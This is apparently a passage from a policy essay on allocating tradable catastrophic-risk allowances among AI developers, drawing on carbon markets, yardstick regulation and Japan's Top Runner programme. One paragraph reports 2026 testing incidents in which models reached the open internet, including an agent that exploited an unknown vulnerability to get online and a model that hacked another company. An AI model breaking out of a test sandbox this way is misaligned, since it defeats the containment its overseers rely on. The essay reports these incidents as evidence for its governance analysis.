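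None of these units covers both building and using AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, considers the individual model a poor target for regulation because capabilities and risks increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A regulator could instead assess each developer's whole operation and use separate units for training and deployment, much as the EU has separate benchmarks for clinker and paper.

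### Two rules for the same three developers

Suppose one unit of risk is a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and the budget is 100 units, or 0.1 per cent a year. Developers A, B and C produce 100, 60 and 40 units of output, with risk intensities of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 units of risk per unit of output. They create 40, 36 and 40 units of risk, a total of 116, which is 16 over budget.

Under the uniform benchmark rule, the regulator multiplies each developer's output by the same reference intensity. If it uses A's intensity of 0.4, the developers receive 40, 24 and 16. These add up to only 80, so the regulator can scale them up to 50, 30 and 20. Dividing each allowance by the developer's own intensity gives permitted outputs of 125, 50 and 20.

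Under the merit-share rule, intensity affects the allowance itself. One version divides the budget in proportion to each developer's output divided by its intensity. That gives the developers weights of 250, 100 and 40, and allowances of about 64, 26 and 10. The permitted outputs are about 160, 43 and 10.

For comparison, the table adds allocation by past use, known as *grandfathering*. Each cell shows the allowance, then the output it permits.

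| Rule | A | B | C | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (current risk and output) | 40 → 100 | 36 → 60 | 40 → 40 | 200 |
| Grandfathering | 34.5 → 86 | 31 → 52 | 34.5 → 34.5 | 172 |
| Uniform benchmark of 0.4, not scaled up | 40 → 100 | 24 → 40 | 16 → 16 | 156 |
| Uniform benchmark, scaled to the budget | 50 → 125 | 30 → 50 | 20 → 20 | 195 |
| Merit share | 64 → 160 | 26 → 43 | 10 → 10 | 213 |

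The merit share yields about 9 per cent more activity than the scaled uniform rule for the same total risk, because it lets A grow by 60 per cent and cuts C to a quarter of its former size.

It also gives C a stronger reason to improve. If C lowers its intensity from 1.0 to 0.8, the uniform rule leaves its allowance at 20 and lets its output rise from 20 to 25. The merit share raises its allowance from 10.3 to 12.5 and its output from 10.3 to 15.6, an increase of about half. The extra allowance comes from A and B, even though neither has changed anything. A measurement error that understated C's intensity would have the same effects as a real improvement.

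How far to favour safe developers is a policy choice. For example, the regulator could divide output by the square of intensity, which would give allowances of about 75, 20 and 5. The arithmetic doesn't determine the right exponent, and the EU system provides no precedent.

If the regulator scales allowances to match the budget, the choice of benchmark does not change what each developer gets. A benchmark of 0.6 would give the three developers 60, 36 and 24, or 120 in total, and a correction factor of 100/120 would bring them back to 50, 30 and 20. Each developer's allowance per unit of output is the budget divided by total output, here 0.5. The best performer's intensity affects the result only if the regulator declines to scale up, which would leave 20 units for auction, for newcomers or as a safety margin. Newcomers would need such a reserve because, with no past output, they would get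 nothing under either rule.

The number of benchmarks also matters. If the regulator set one for coding agents and another for models that design proteins, developers would compete only with others in their field, and nobody would lose allowances for working in a risky one. But the riskier field would get more of the budget per unit of output, just as the EU gives more allowances for a tonne of clinker than for a tonne of tissue paper. A single benchmark for all fields would instead push activity towards safer uses of AI.

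The two rules also become more alike over time if the regulator keeps updating its output figures. Suppose the developers use their full allowances under the uniform rule and reach outputs of 125, 50 and 20. Based on those outputs, the next round's allowances are 64, 26 and 10, the same as under the merit share in the first round. In the second round, the merit share gives about 83, 15 and 2. With regular updates and constant intensities, both rules eventually give A almost all of the total allowance. A fixed baseline prevents this but soon becomes outdated in a fast-growing industry.

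Compute is an especially risky measure of output under the merit share, which counts wasted calculations twice, as higher output and as lower intensity. If C doubles its calculations without changing the danger, its measured output rises to 80 and its measured intensity falls to 0.5. Its allowance then rises from 20 to 33 under the uniform rule and from 10 to 31 under the merit share.

### What trading would change

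If developers can sell allowances, the initial allocation no longer determines how much each one produces. One allowance lets A produce 2.5 units of output, B about 1.7 and C only 1, so A can outbid the others if all three value output equally. When C sells its 20 allowances to A under the uniform rule, C's output falls by 20 units and A's rises by 50. If A could expand without limit at the same intensity, it would hold the whole budget and produce 250 units under either rule. The choice of rule would then affect only how much A pays its rivals.

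The model in *AI Cap-and-Trade* has the same property. A company chooses a number of computations *x*, weighing better performance, which depends on a parameter *k*, against a cost of *a* per computation. Without a scheme, it chooses *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). If it can also buy or sell the right to compute at a price of *b* per computation, it chooses *x* = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). With *k* = 1 and both *a* and *b* at 0.01, the scheme reduces the number of computations from 10 to about 7. The company's free allocation does not appear in either formula and affects only how much the company buys or sells. The model treats the price as fixed, but in a real market it would depend on the total number of allowances.

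This result might not hold for two reasons. As in an auction, a less safe developer might pay more, and C would buy A's allowances if a unit of output were worth over 2.5 times as much to C as to A. With only a few developers, A might also refuse to sell to a rival at any price, in which case the initial allocation would matter a great deal.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* also lets companies save unused allowances for later years. This is awkward for catastrophic risk, because a developer could save allowances while its models were weak and use them all when its models became dangerous. The AI Futures Project expects the early stages of rapid AI progress to carry less risk than later ones, so it would set its maximum monthly cap above the average. Saving allowances would similarly permit above-average risk in some months, but the developer would choose which months.

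### Three published proposals

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, describes permits based on both computing power and risk. Christoph is a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who works on the economics of AI governance, according to the World Economic Forum. Under his scheme, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes and caps the total compute available for them. Developers need permits, and a *risk multiplier* based on independent evaluations sets how many permits each unit of compute requires. Random audits and rising penalties enforce the cap.

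The multiplier serves as a risk intensity. If it were 0.4 for A and 1.0 for C, 40 permits would let A use 100 units of compute and C use 40. But Christoph expects the regulator to auction permits, so being safer reduces the number a developer needs instead of increasing the number it receives. His scheme therefore follows neither of the two allocation rules, though it rewards the same behaviour.

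It also leaves unclear what the cap limits. If A bought all 100 permits, it could use 250 units of compute, so a cap on permits limits risk-weighted compute and lets actual compute vary. Christoph gives no method for the hardest part, turning evaluation results into a multiplier. He acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split up large training runs to stay below the threshold.

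The allocation formula in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Bornstein and Bedi, is more explicit:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of computations a company performs when running models for customers, and the benchmark is the power needed per computation. Dividing a company's allowances by its own power use per computation gives the number of computations it may perform. If every company's assistance factor is 1, this is the uniform benchmark rule. Under the paper's scheme, the regulator can, for example, raise the factor to reward clean energy or lower it to punish past violations.

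The same formula can produce the merit share. If the regulator sets each developer's assistance factor to the benchmark divided by that developer's intensity, the three developers get factors of 1, 0.67 and 0.4 and allowances of 40, 16 and 6.4. Scaling these allowances to the budget gives 64, 26 and 10. Bornstein and Bedi do not propose setting the factors this way, and their formula has no correction factor to keep the total within a fixed budget.

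Their scheme targets energy efficiency rather than catastrophic risk, so a company that halves its power use per computation may run twice as many computations, however dangerous those are. They also exempt training because they fear a cap would harm research. That exemption is a serious gap for catastrophic risk, because models acquire dangerous capabilities during training.

Mehta starts from banking rules, which make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. His proposal covers AI systems that companies use internally. Its central measure, *effective compute-at-risk*, is a model's training compute multiplied by an autonomy factor and a reach factor, each between 0 and 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it is as autonomous as any system in the industry so far, and 1 for reach if it is as widely deployed as any.

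In Mehta's worked example, a company uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train the research agent with 400 users. The agent has broad access to tools but cannot deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is 0.15, and would be lower if its code did not feed into other systems. Multiplying operations, autonomy and reach gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, which give 6.4 × 10²⁵. The incomplete disclosure therefore moves the agent into his strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10²⁵.

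Two other measures show whether the company's safety work is adequate for that tier. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the agent, but Mehta gives less weight to hours from testers who work for the company or have limited access. The weighted total is 588 hours, below the minimum of 1,000. The agent also scores 0.62 for consistent safe behaviour, below the required 0.75. The company would have to restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to the software pipeline until an independent audit, and add no users or tools in the meantime. All the thresholds are illustrative.

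Compute-at-risk measures how much damage a model could do if it went wrong, but not how likely that is. It is therefore closer to a unit of output than to a unit of risk, and probably a better one than raw compute because it includes autonomy and reach. In its present form, it would not work with a fixed budget. A budget needs a unit that means the same thing every year, and Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry. If another company released a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the agent's autonomy factor would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its compute-at-risk would halve, though the agent had not changed. Mehta's proposal also has no industry-wide total to divide among companies, and it uses the scores to set each company's safeguards instead.

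### Adding up risks that are not independent

A tonne of carbon dioxide from a paper mill warms the planet as much as a tonne from a steelworks, so regulators can add them. Probabilities combine differently. If the developers' risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*ₐ)(1 − *p*ᵦ)(1 − *p*꜀)

where the three *p*'s are the risks from A, B and C. For allowances of 50, 30 and 20 units, this comes to 0.09997 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent from simple addition. The difference is negligible here but grows with the risks. Three developers at 10 per cent each have a combined risk of 27.1 per cent, not 30.

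Dependence between developers has a larger effect. If A would cause a catastrophe whenever B or C did, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be A's 0.05 per cent, half the budget. For given individual risks, correlation makes it less likely that anything goes wrong but more likely that several things go wrong together. Adding the risks never understates the chance of at least one catastrophe, so it is cautious if the individual figures are right. Adding expected harms is accurate if two disasters at once are only twice as bad as one, but they could be far worse if the first used up the capacity to deal with the second.

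Correlation is more harmful when it affects the estimates. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a safety test misses a serious danger, in which case the real risk is ten times the measured one. If the three developers use separate tests that fail independently, the chance that all three figures are wrong is 1 in 1,000. If they share a test, it is 1 in 10. When all three are wrong, the total risk is 1,000 units instead of 100. The average is 190 units whether or not they share a test, but sharing one makes the 1,000-unit outcome 100 times as likely.

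Several developers already depend on the same testers. In 2026 Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests on AI models, said that breaches involving models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all one issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, trace the Anthropic and Meta incidents to configuration errors that gave the models access to the open internet, but report that in an OpenAI incident an agent exploited an unknown vulnerability to get online.

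The developers disclosed the breaches separately, with Google last. In early August, Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A regulator relying on the developers' disclosures could have mistaken one fault for four independent ones. The breaches show that developers share causes of failure, but because none was a catastrophe, they don't show how strongly the developers' catastrophic risks are correlated.

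Mehta lists other connections that a regulator could monitor, including shared training data, cloud providers, evaluation suites and software tools, and staff who move between companies. One warning sign would be that the same method of bypassing safeguards works at two or more companies within a reporting period. He concedes that the measurements for this do not exist yet, and that banking regulators needed decades of reporting to build theirs.

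Shared causes also make it unclear whose allowance should cover a risk. Suppose two developers rely on the same safeguard, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and a failure at either company would cause the catastrophe. Each developer's risk is 1 per cent, but their combined risk is also 1 per cent and would not change if one shut down. A regulator could count the full 1 per cent, half of it or nothing against each developer's allowance, and better measurement would not settle the question. *CENTRY* has the same difficulty with the components of a single AI system. It does not claim that their risks are independent, and its rating procedure determines which component is assigned the risk from their interactions.

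One developer's activity can also change another's risk. The AI Futures Project notes that competitors may steal a leading company's model or train their own on its outputs, and that such effects are hard to include in a company's risk assessment. A careful developer could stay within its allowance while its model enables a careless competitor to exceed theirs.

Units of risk are also not fully interchangeable. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 60,000 deaths and a 1-in-a-million chance of 60 million deaths both come to 60 expected deaths, but a society might accept one and refuse the other. If developers could trade freely between them, the budget could stay constant while the worst possible outcome became much worse. The AI Futures Project suggests regulating several levels of severity, up to extinction. Separate budgets for each level would prevent these trades but leave fewer trading partners in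 each market.

The regulator could keep part of the budget in reserve for shared risks. In the example, a benchmark of 0.4 without scaling leaves 20 units unallocated but reduces total output from 195 to 156. The right size for the reserve depends on how often a shared fault would lead to a catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

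## When lower risk per unit leads to higher total risk

In the examples so far, the regulator fixed a budget and then scaled the allowances to fit it. Some existing climate schemes instead limit emissions per unit of output, so total emissions depend on how much companies produce. Tying allowances to output also makes it cheaper to produce more, which affects the market even when the total is fixed.

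### How free allowances subsidise output

Suppose developers can trade allowances at a price *p* per unit of risk. A developer with output *q* and risk intensity *r* needs *rq* allowances. If it receives a fixed number *F* for free, it pays *p*(*rq* − *F*) for the rest, and each extra unit of output costs it *pr*. If the regulator instead gives it *b* free allowances per unit of output, the developer pays *p*(*rq* − *bq*), and each extra unit costs it only *p*(*r* − *b*), so the free allowances subsidize output by *pb* per unit.

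The table applies this to the three developers from the previous section, with an invented price of €1 million per unit of risk. The uniform benchmark is 0.5. The merit share gives A, B and C about 0.64, 0.43 and 0.26 allowances per unit of output.

| Developer | Intensity | Cost of an extra unit, fixed allocation | Uniform benchmark | Merit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | €400,000 | earns €100,000 | earns €240,000 |
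| B | 0.6 | €600,000 | €100,000 | €170,000 |
| C | 1.0 | €1,000,000 | €500,000 | €740,000 |

Under both output-based rules, A profits from the allowances on every unit it adds, even though each unit adds risk. The merit share gives the largest subsidy to the safest developer. Developers still gain from becoming safer under either rule.

In *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues*, the economist Carolyn Fischer described this combination of a tax on emissions and a subsidy for output in several environmental policies: tradable performance standards, emissions taxes that the government refunds according to market share, and permits allocated by output.

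The subsidy is usually weaker in practice, because regulators base allowances on past output and a developer has to wait for them. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009), in *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?*, work out the effect when the base is average output over the previous five years. An extra unit today then adds a fifth of *b* to the allocation in each of the next five years. With a constant price, the subsidy is worth

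0.2*pb*(*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + *δ*⁴ + *δ*⁵)

where *δ* is what a euro received next year is worth to the company today. If *δ* is 0.9, the subsidy keeps 74 per cent of its full value. If *δ* is 0.5, as it might be for a company that expects the next two years to decide a race, only 19 per cent remains. But the delay matters less if allowances become more expensive. For the impatient company, a price that doubled every year would restore the whole subsidy. The EU's rule that output must change by 15 per cent before a plant's allocation changes weakens the incentive further, since smaller increases bring no extra allowances.

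### The effect under a fixed total

If the number of allowances is fixed, the subsidy raises their price but can't increase total risk. Suppose all developers have an intensity of 0.6, and the last unit of output that the budget permits is worth €600,000 more than it costs to produce. With fixed allocations, developers bid the price of an allowance up to €1 million, since they need 0.6 of one for that unit. If the regulator gives them 0.4 allowances per unit and auctions the remaining third of the budget, they need to buy only 0.2 for each extra unit and will pay up to €3 million per allowance. Output and total risk are the same in both cases.

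When developers differ, a higher price also changes who produces. C pays 0.6*p* more than A for an extra unit, whatever the benchmark. If the price tripled from €1 million to €3 million, that gap would grow from €600,000 to €1.8 million, and output would move from C to A.

In an industry with few companies, the subsidy is smaller than *pb*. When A adds a unit of output, the regulator has to reduce the allowance per unit for everyone to stay within the budget, so A receives slightly less for each of the 100 units it already produces. Its allocation rises by about 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the combined allocation of B and C falls by the same 0.25. At the original price, A would pay €150,000 for the extra unit instead of earning €100,000.

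Even under a fixed total, the subsidy can do harm by changing how companies reduce emissions or risk. Fischer and Fox (2005), in *Output-Based Allocation of Emissions Permits for Mitigating Tax and Trade Interactions*, modelled auctions, fixed free allocations and output-based allocations. They found that output-based allocation limits price increases and encourages lower energy intensity, but weakens the incentive to conserve energy. For AI, the counterpart of conserving energy is choosing not to train or run a model. A developer with output-based allowances would therefore rely more on safeguards and less on restraint. Relying on safeguards would be poorly suited to the gravest risks if Campos and colleagues are right that few safeguards work against them.

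Output-based allocation also tends to raise the total cost of meeting a limit, because some companies keep producing when cutting output would be cheaper. According to the literature summarised in *Allocation of Emissions Permits in a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program*, this is the general result when pollution is the only flaw in the market. Output-based allocation can help when the market has other flaws, such as taxes that already discourage production.

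### The effect when only intensity is limited

Total risk is intensity times output, so it falls only if output grows by a smaller factor than intensity shrinks. If an industry halves its intensity, doubling its output leaves total risk unchanged, and tripling its output raises total risk by 50 per cent. A fall in intensity of *x*, expressed as a fraction, offsets output growth of up to *x*/(1 − *x*). A 10 per cent fall offsets growth of 11 per cent, and a 90 per cent fall offsets a tenfold increase in output.

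A limit on intensity can itself cause output to grow. Suppose A makes 20 units with an intensity of 0.4 and C makes 40 with an intensity of 1.0. Their total risk is 48 and their average intensity is 0.8. If the regulator requires an average of 0.7, C could halve its output to meet the requirement, which would reduce total risk to 28. A could also meet it by doubling its own output, but total risk would then rise to 56.

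Holland and colleagues studied this problem in low-carbon fuel standards, which limit the average emissions per unit of energy in a region's fuel. California began work on one in 2007. In Holland and colleagues' model, a producer pays *λ*(*β* − *s*) on an extra unit of fuel, where *β* is the fuel's emissions per unit, *s* is the standard and *λ* is the price of a permit. This has the same form as *p*(*r* − *b*). The standard therefore taxes fuels with emissions above *s* and subsidizes those below it, and producers can always create more permits by making more clean fuel. The paper proves that total emissions can rise, but only if total energy production also rises.

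Emissions are more likely to rise when companies can easily expand clean production but find it hard to cut dirty production. A lenient limit also makes a rise more likely. If the limit in the example were 0.9, A would earn 0.5 permits per unit and C would need 0.1. With a limit of 0.5, A would earn 0.1 and C would need 0.5. A regulator that started with a lenient limit to avoid disrupting the industry would therefore subsidise growth most at the beginning.

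Holland and colleagues simulated the US market for petrol and ethanol, starting from 2005 prices and quantities, to see how likely an increase was in practice. They assumed that ethanol emits 25 per cent less than petrol per unit of energy. Their two main scenarios differ in how strongly supply and demand respond to price. The table shows the effect of cutting emissions per unit of energy by 10 per cent. The last row gives the cost of achieving the same emissions with a limit based on past output.

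| | Weak response to price | Strong response to price |
|---|---|---|
| Total emissions | −25% | −20% |
| Total fuel output | −17% | −11% |
| Cost per tonne avoided, intensity standard | $2,272 | $307 |
| Cost per tonne avoided, limit based on past output | $868 | $60 |

Emissions fell by more than 10 per cent because total fuel output also fell. Ethanol had to grow from 2 per cent of the fuel supply to about 40 per cent, which was expensive and raised the price of fuel. Output grew in only one run of the main scenarios, by less than 0.1 per cent, and emissions still fell slightly.

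These results are only partly reassuring for AI. The simulation models a mature market where demand responds weakly to price and does not grow on its own. Demand for AI is growing fast, and a developer can run more copies of a safe model more easily than a fuel company can build an ethanol industry. A shortage of chips or electricity could slow that expansion for a while.

The simulation also helps explain why politicians like intensity standards. In the strong-response scenario, petrol costs $2.87 a gallon under the intensity standard, compared with $3.52 under the limit based on past output. Consumers lose about half as much, even though society as a whole pays five times as much per tonne.

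### China's intensity-based carbon market

China has the world's largest carbon market and allocates allowances based on emissions per unit of output. Global Times' *China's cumulative carbon emission trading volume exceeds 1 billion tonnes* (2026) reports that the market covers about 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, over 65 per cent of the country's emissions. According to *China National ETS*, a profile by ICAP, an international partnership on carbon markets, the "cap" is the sum of all the companies' allocations. The government adjusts these to actual production, so the cap rises if a power company generates more electricity.

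ICAP estimates that the cap was about 4.5 billion tonnes a year in 2019 and 2020 and 5.2 billion in 2023. It rose to about 8 billion in 2024, mainly because steel, cement and aluminium joined the market. S&P Global, citing the environment ministry, reports that covered emissions rose from 4.5 billion tonnes in 2021 to 5.2 billion in 2024.

The ministry reports that carbon emissions per unit of fossil-fuel power fell by 10.8 per cent between 2018 and 2024, which would offset output growth of about 12 per cent. Covered emissions rose by about 16 per cent, so output must have grown faster than emissions per unit fell, although the dates don't match exactly and the rules on which plants to include also changed.

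None of this shows that the market caused emissions to rise. Electricity use was growing anyway, and emissions might have been higher without the market. Global Times reports an official claim that China reduced emissions from thermal power by about 530 million tonnes in 2021–2025, but gives no baseline. If the baseline is less efficient power stations producing the same electricity, the claim could be true even if total emissions rose.

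China's rules also put little pressure on companies, which makes it harder to learn from the results. Coal power companies never have to cover a shortfall of more than 20 per cent of their emissions, and gas plants don't have to cover any. For most steel, cement and aluminium production, the 2025 allocation equals a plant's own emissions, with a small adjustment for its performance:

allowances = emissions × (1 − 0.15 × *d*)

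Here *d* is the proportion by which the plant's intensity is above or below a reference value for its sector. The adjustment cannot exceed 3 per cent in either direction. Suppose a plant at the reference value emits 100,000 tonnes and then cuts this to 99,000 without reducing output. It receives about 99,150 allowances, which leaves it 150 to sell. Under an ordinary product benchmark, it would have kept all 100,000 and could have sold 1,000. The Chinese formula gives the plant only about 15 per cent of the usual reward.

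China plans to move to absolute limits on emissions. *China's carbon market to introduce absolute emissions caps from 2027* (Gas Processing News, 2025) describes a cabinet plan to introduce these limits by 2027 in industries with relatively stable emissions. The national market would be based on them by 2030, with a mix of free and paid allowances. In January 2026, a ministry official told People's Daily that the government would set the total in advance and divide it among companies.

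That had not happened by late 2026. A September allocation plan keeps free, intensity-based allowances for all four sectors, according to LexisNexis China's *MEE Releases Allowance Allocation Plan for National Carbon Market* (2026). It keeps the 2025 method for steel, cement and aluminium and adjusts the benchmarks for power. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* notes that China's five-year plan to 2030 gives more weight to carbon intensity and sets no absolute limit on national emissions.

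최's *中 탄소배출권 거래량 10억t 돌파, 2027년 유화분야로 확대* reports that the ministry repeated in October that absolute limits would come first in industries with stable emissions. The ministry also wants to cut emissions per unit of product by about 3 per cent in the covered industries, which would offset output growth of only about 3 per cent.

Limits on total emissions are politically easier to start in stable industries, because a limit near current emissions costs them little. But an intensity rule does the most harm in growing industries. An AI regulator that began with an intensity standard and planned to add a cap on total risk later would probably meet more resistance each year, as companies invested expecting to keep expanding.

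### The case for subsidising output

The main defence of output-based allocation is that strict rules in one place can push production to another. In *Output-Based Allocation of Environmental Policy Revenues and Imperfect Competition*, Fischer (2002) gives this as a reason for subsidising output when some polluters are exempt. The EU gives industry free allowances for the same reason, and López Hernández notes that this shift, known as carbon leakage, can even increase global emissions.

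The same could happen with AI risk. Suppose a strict rule makes A cut 10 units of output, which removes 4 units of risk. If an unregulated developer with an intensity of 1.0 replaces more than 4 of the 10 units of output, total risk rises.

Output-based allowances reduce the pressure to leave while still rewarding safety. At €1 million per unit of risk, a developer with an intensity of 0.5 that had to buy every allowance would pay €500,000 for each extra unit of output. With a benchmark of 0.5, it would pay nothing for the extra output but would still earn €1 million for each unit of risk it eliminated.

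An AI company could move some of its work more easily than a cement maker, which has to build a new plant and ship a heavy product. The AI company could rent computing power abroad and serve the same customers over the internet. Activity could also shift without any company moving, if customers switched to a foreign model or to one they could download and run themselves. But large developers need huge numbers of chips, reliable electricity and scarce specialists, and few countries can offer all of these. No regulator has charged developers for the risk they create, so nobody knows how many would leave, and the companies would have an incentive to exaggerate how likely they were to do so.

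A regulator could require allowances from any developer that sells to customers in its territory, wherever the model runs. This would resemble the EU's carbon charge on imports. It would not cover internal research that a company moved abroad, and the AI Futures Project considers internal research the more dangerous use of AI.

The subsidy is justified only if the lost output would otherwise move somewhere more dangerous. If the work would otherwise not happen, or would go to a safer developer, the subsidy has no such benefit, and it adds risk unless total risk is fixed. A fixed total also weakens the protection against leakage as the industry grows. If the three developers doubled their output, the regulator would have to cut the benchmark from 0.5 to 0.25. At the same price and with the uniform benchmark, A would then pay €150,000 per extra unit instead of earning €100,000. In a fast-growing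 industry, a regulator can't both keep the original subsidy and hold total risk constant unless intensity falls as fast as output grows.

### Designs that limit the total

Whether a scheme subsidises output is a separate question from whether total risk can grow.

| Design | Does a growing developer get more free allowances? | Can total permitted risk grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed total, sold at auction | No | No |
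| Output-based, with a binding correction factor | Yes | No |
| Based on output in a fixed past period | No | Only if the regulator updates the period |
| Based on a fixed share of other developers' output | No | Yes |
| Intensity standard alone | Yes | Yes |

A correction factor limits the total only if the regulator applies it to every allowance. Allowances for newcomers, and for any developer exempt from the reduction, have to come out of the same budget. A regulator that adjusted allocations to actual production at the end of the year, as China does, would also have to recalculate the factor then.

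A frozen base, by contrast, does not subsidise extra output. In the version that Holland and colleagues analyse, the regulator multiplies the standard by output in a past period. With past output of 200 and a standard of 0.5, the developers may create 100 units of risk however much they produce later. Each extra unit of output therefore costs them the full *pr*.

The period is hard to choose. Companies that know it in advance may overproduce during it, and a company that was going to close anyway gets a windfall. If the regulator gives newcomers allowances on top of the existing ones, the total grows again. Updating the frozen base often would turn it into a moving average and bring back part of the subsidy.

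Holland and colleagues also describe a rule that bases each company's allocation on a fixed share of what the others produce. A company gains no allowances by growing, so it faces the full cost of its emissions. But when demand is high and all companies expand, all their allocations grow. They consider this flexibility an advantage for fuel, but for catastrophic risk it would allow the most risk when the industry was growing fastest.

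A regulator could also keep an intensity standard and tighten it in line with growth. If output grew by 50 per cent a year, the standard would have to fall by a third each year, from 0.5 to about 0.15 after three years. The EU's benchmarks fall by at most 2.5 per cent of their starting value a year. Unlike a correction factor, which adjusts to actual growth, a schedule depends on a forecast. If the regulator planned for 50 per cent growth and output doubled instead, permitted risk would rise by a third in one year.

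## Judging developers against one another

A regulator that tightens a standard on a schedule has to guess how fast developers can improve. It could instead base the standard on the results they achieve, as the EU does for industrial plants by averaging the emissions of the cleanest tenth. Economists have developed another method, called yardstick competition, and Japan uses a third for household appliances.

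### Yardstick competition

A local monopoly has little reason to cut its costs if the regulator sets a price that covers whatever it spends. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms. In the simplest version, with *N* firms, the price for firm *i* is the mean unit cost of all the others:

*p*ᵢ = (sum of *c*ⱼ over every firm *j* except *i*) / (*N* − 1)

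A firm's own cost does not affect the price it may charge. If three firms have unit costs of €10, €12 and €14, the regulator lets them charge €13, €12 and €11, each price being the average of the other two firms' costs. The third firm loses €3 on every unit. If it cuts its cost to €13, its price stays at €11 and it keeps the whole euro it saves on each unit. It will keep investing in efficiency until an extra euro of spending saves no more than a euro, which is also where society would want it to stop. A lump-sum payment, equal to the average amount the other firms spend on cutting their costs, lets an efficient firm recover that spending.

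The same formula works for risk if risk intensity *r* replaces cost. A developer's yardstick is then the mean risk intensity of its rivals, and its allowance is that yardstick times its output. The table applies this to the three developers from earlier sections, who produce 100, 60 and 40 units of output under a budget of 100 units of risk.

| Developer | Own intensity | Yardstick | Allowance before scaling | Allowance scaled to budget | Permitted output |
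|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 80 | 56.3 | 141 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 42 | 29.6 | 49 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 20 | 14.1 | 14 |
| Total | | | 142 | 100 | 204 |

The safest developer gets the most generous yardstick because its rivals are less safe. Total output is between the 195 units under the uniform benchmark rule and the 213 under the merit share.

The best-known use is in Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, which pays hospitals a fixed amount for each patient based on the diagnosis and on average costs across the country. Shleifer considered this very similar to his scheme. It seemed to hold down spending on inpatients, and in 2000 the government extended the approach to outpatients. Hospitals can also save money by sending patients home too soon, so lower spending doesn't prove that they are more efficient.

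Medicare compares thousands of hospitals, so none of them can move the average much, and it adjusts for the most obvious difference between them by paying separately for each diagnosis. Without that adjustment, it would punish hospitals for having sicker patients. Comparison also works only if the firms don't collude. If they all agreed not to cut costs, the averages they are judged against would stay high and none of them would lose money. Finally, firms have to believe that the regulator will let a firm that falls behind lose money. England and Wales also regulate water companies by comparing them, but there are far fewer to compare, and the competition authority has to consider whether a merger would leave the regulator with too few.

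### Japan's Top Runner programme

*The Top Runner policy concept* (Nordqvist, 2007) reports that new Japanese appliances had largely stopped becoming more efficient by the 1990s. Japan introduced efficiency standards in 1980, but the government seldom revised them and mostly negotiated them with industry. In 1999 it started the Top Runner programme, which bases the standard on the most efficient product already on sale. *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan* (Kim, 2025) reports that the programme now covers 32 products, including windows and insulation.

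The government's guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), describes the procedure. A working group measures all the models on the market, identifies the best, and sets a target by adding the technical progress it expects by a target year three to ten years ahead. The units each manufacturer ships in that category must then meet the target on average. Suppose the best model uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year and the group expects a further 10 per cent improvement. The target is then 90. A company that ships 60,000 units using 80 and 40,000 using 105 averages 90, so it complies even though two-fifths of its units miss the target.

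The guide also lists products that should not set the standard, however efficient they are. The working group ignores custom-made models, models that a company sells at a loss to improve its image, and technologies that have not been proven safe and reliable. It also leaves out categories with only one or two models. Nordqvist adds that the negotiators may disregard a model if its lead depends on a design that competitors have no right to copy.

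Most products beat the working groups' forecasts. The figures in the table come from Kim and from AEEC (2006), a Japanese centre for energy conservation.

| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television sets | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Television sets | 2008–2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
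| Copying machines | 1997–2006 | 30.9% | 72.5% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

The percentages measure different things. For televisions and refrigerators they show the fall in electricity use, but for air conditioners in the first period they show the rise in cooling per unit of electricity. The 67.8 per cent gain means about 40 per cent less electricity for the same cooling. Kim also claims in the slides that every product exceeded expectations, although air conditioners fell short in the second period.

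Refrigerators improved by nearly twice as much as expected two times in a row, which suggests that the targets were too easy. Manufacturers helped to negotiate them, and Nordqvist found no reported case of non-compliance, although a few companies withdrew from a market as the deadline approached. The government can publish the name of a company that misses a target and eventually fine it, but the policy profile *Japan's Top Runner Programme* reports that it has never had to. Another possible explanation is that companies exceeded a standard because they expected the next one to be based on the best product.

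Some of the progress would have happened without the programme. Arakawa and Akimoto (2015), in *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program*, criticise an earlier evaluation for crediting the standards with all of it. They measured how fast the average new air conditioner reduced its electricity use in each period:

- 0.9 per cent a year in the decade before the first standard
- 3.4 per cent a year while companies worked towards the 2004 target
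- 0.2 per cent in 2005, between the two standards
- 2.6 per cent a year while companies worked towards the 2010 target
- 0.1 per cent a year from 2010 to 2013.

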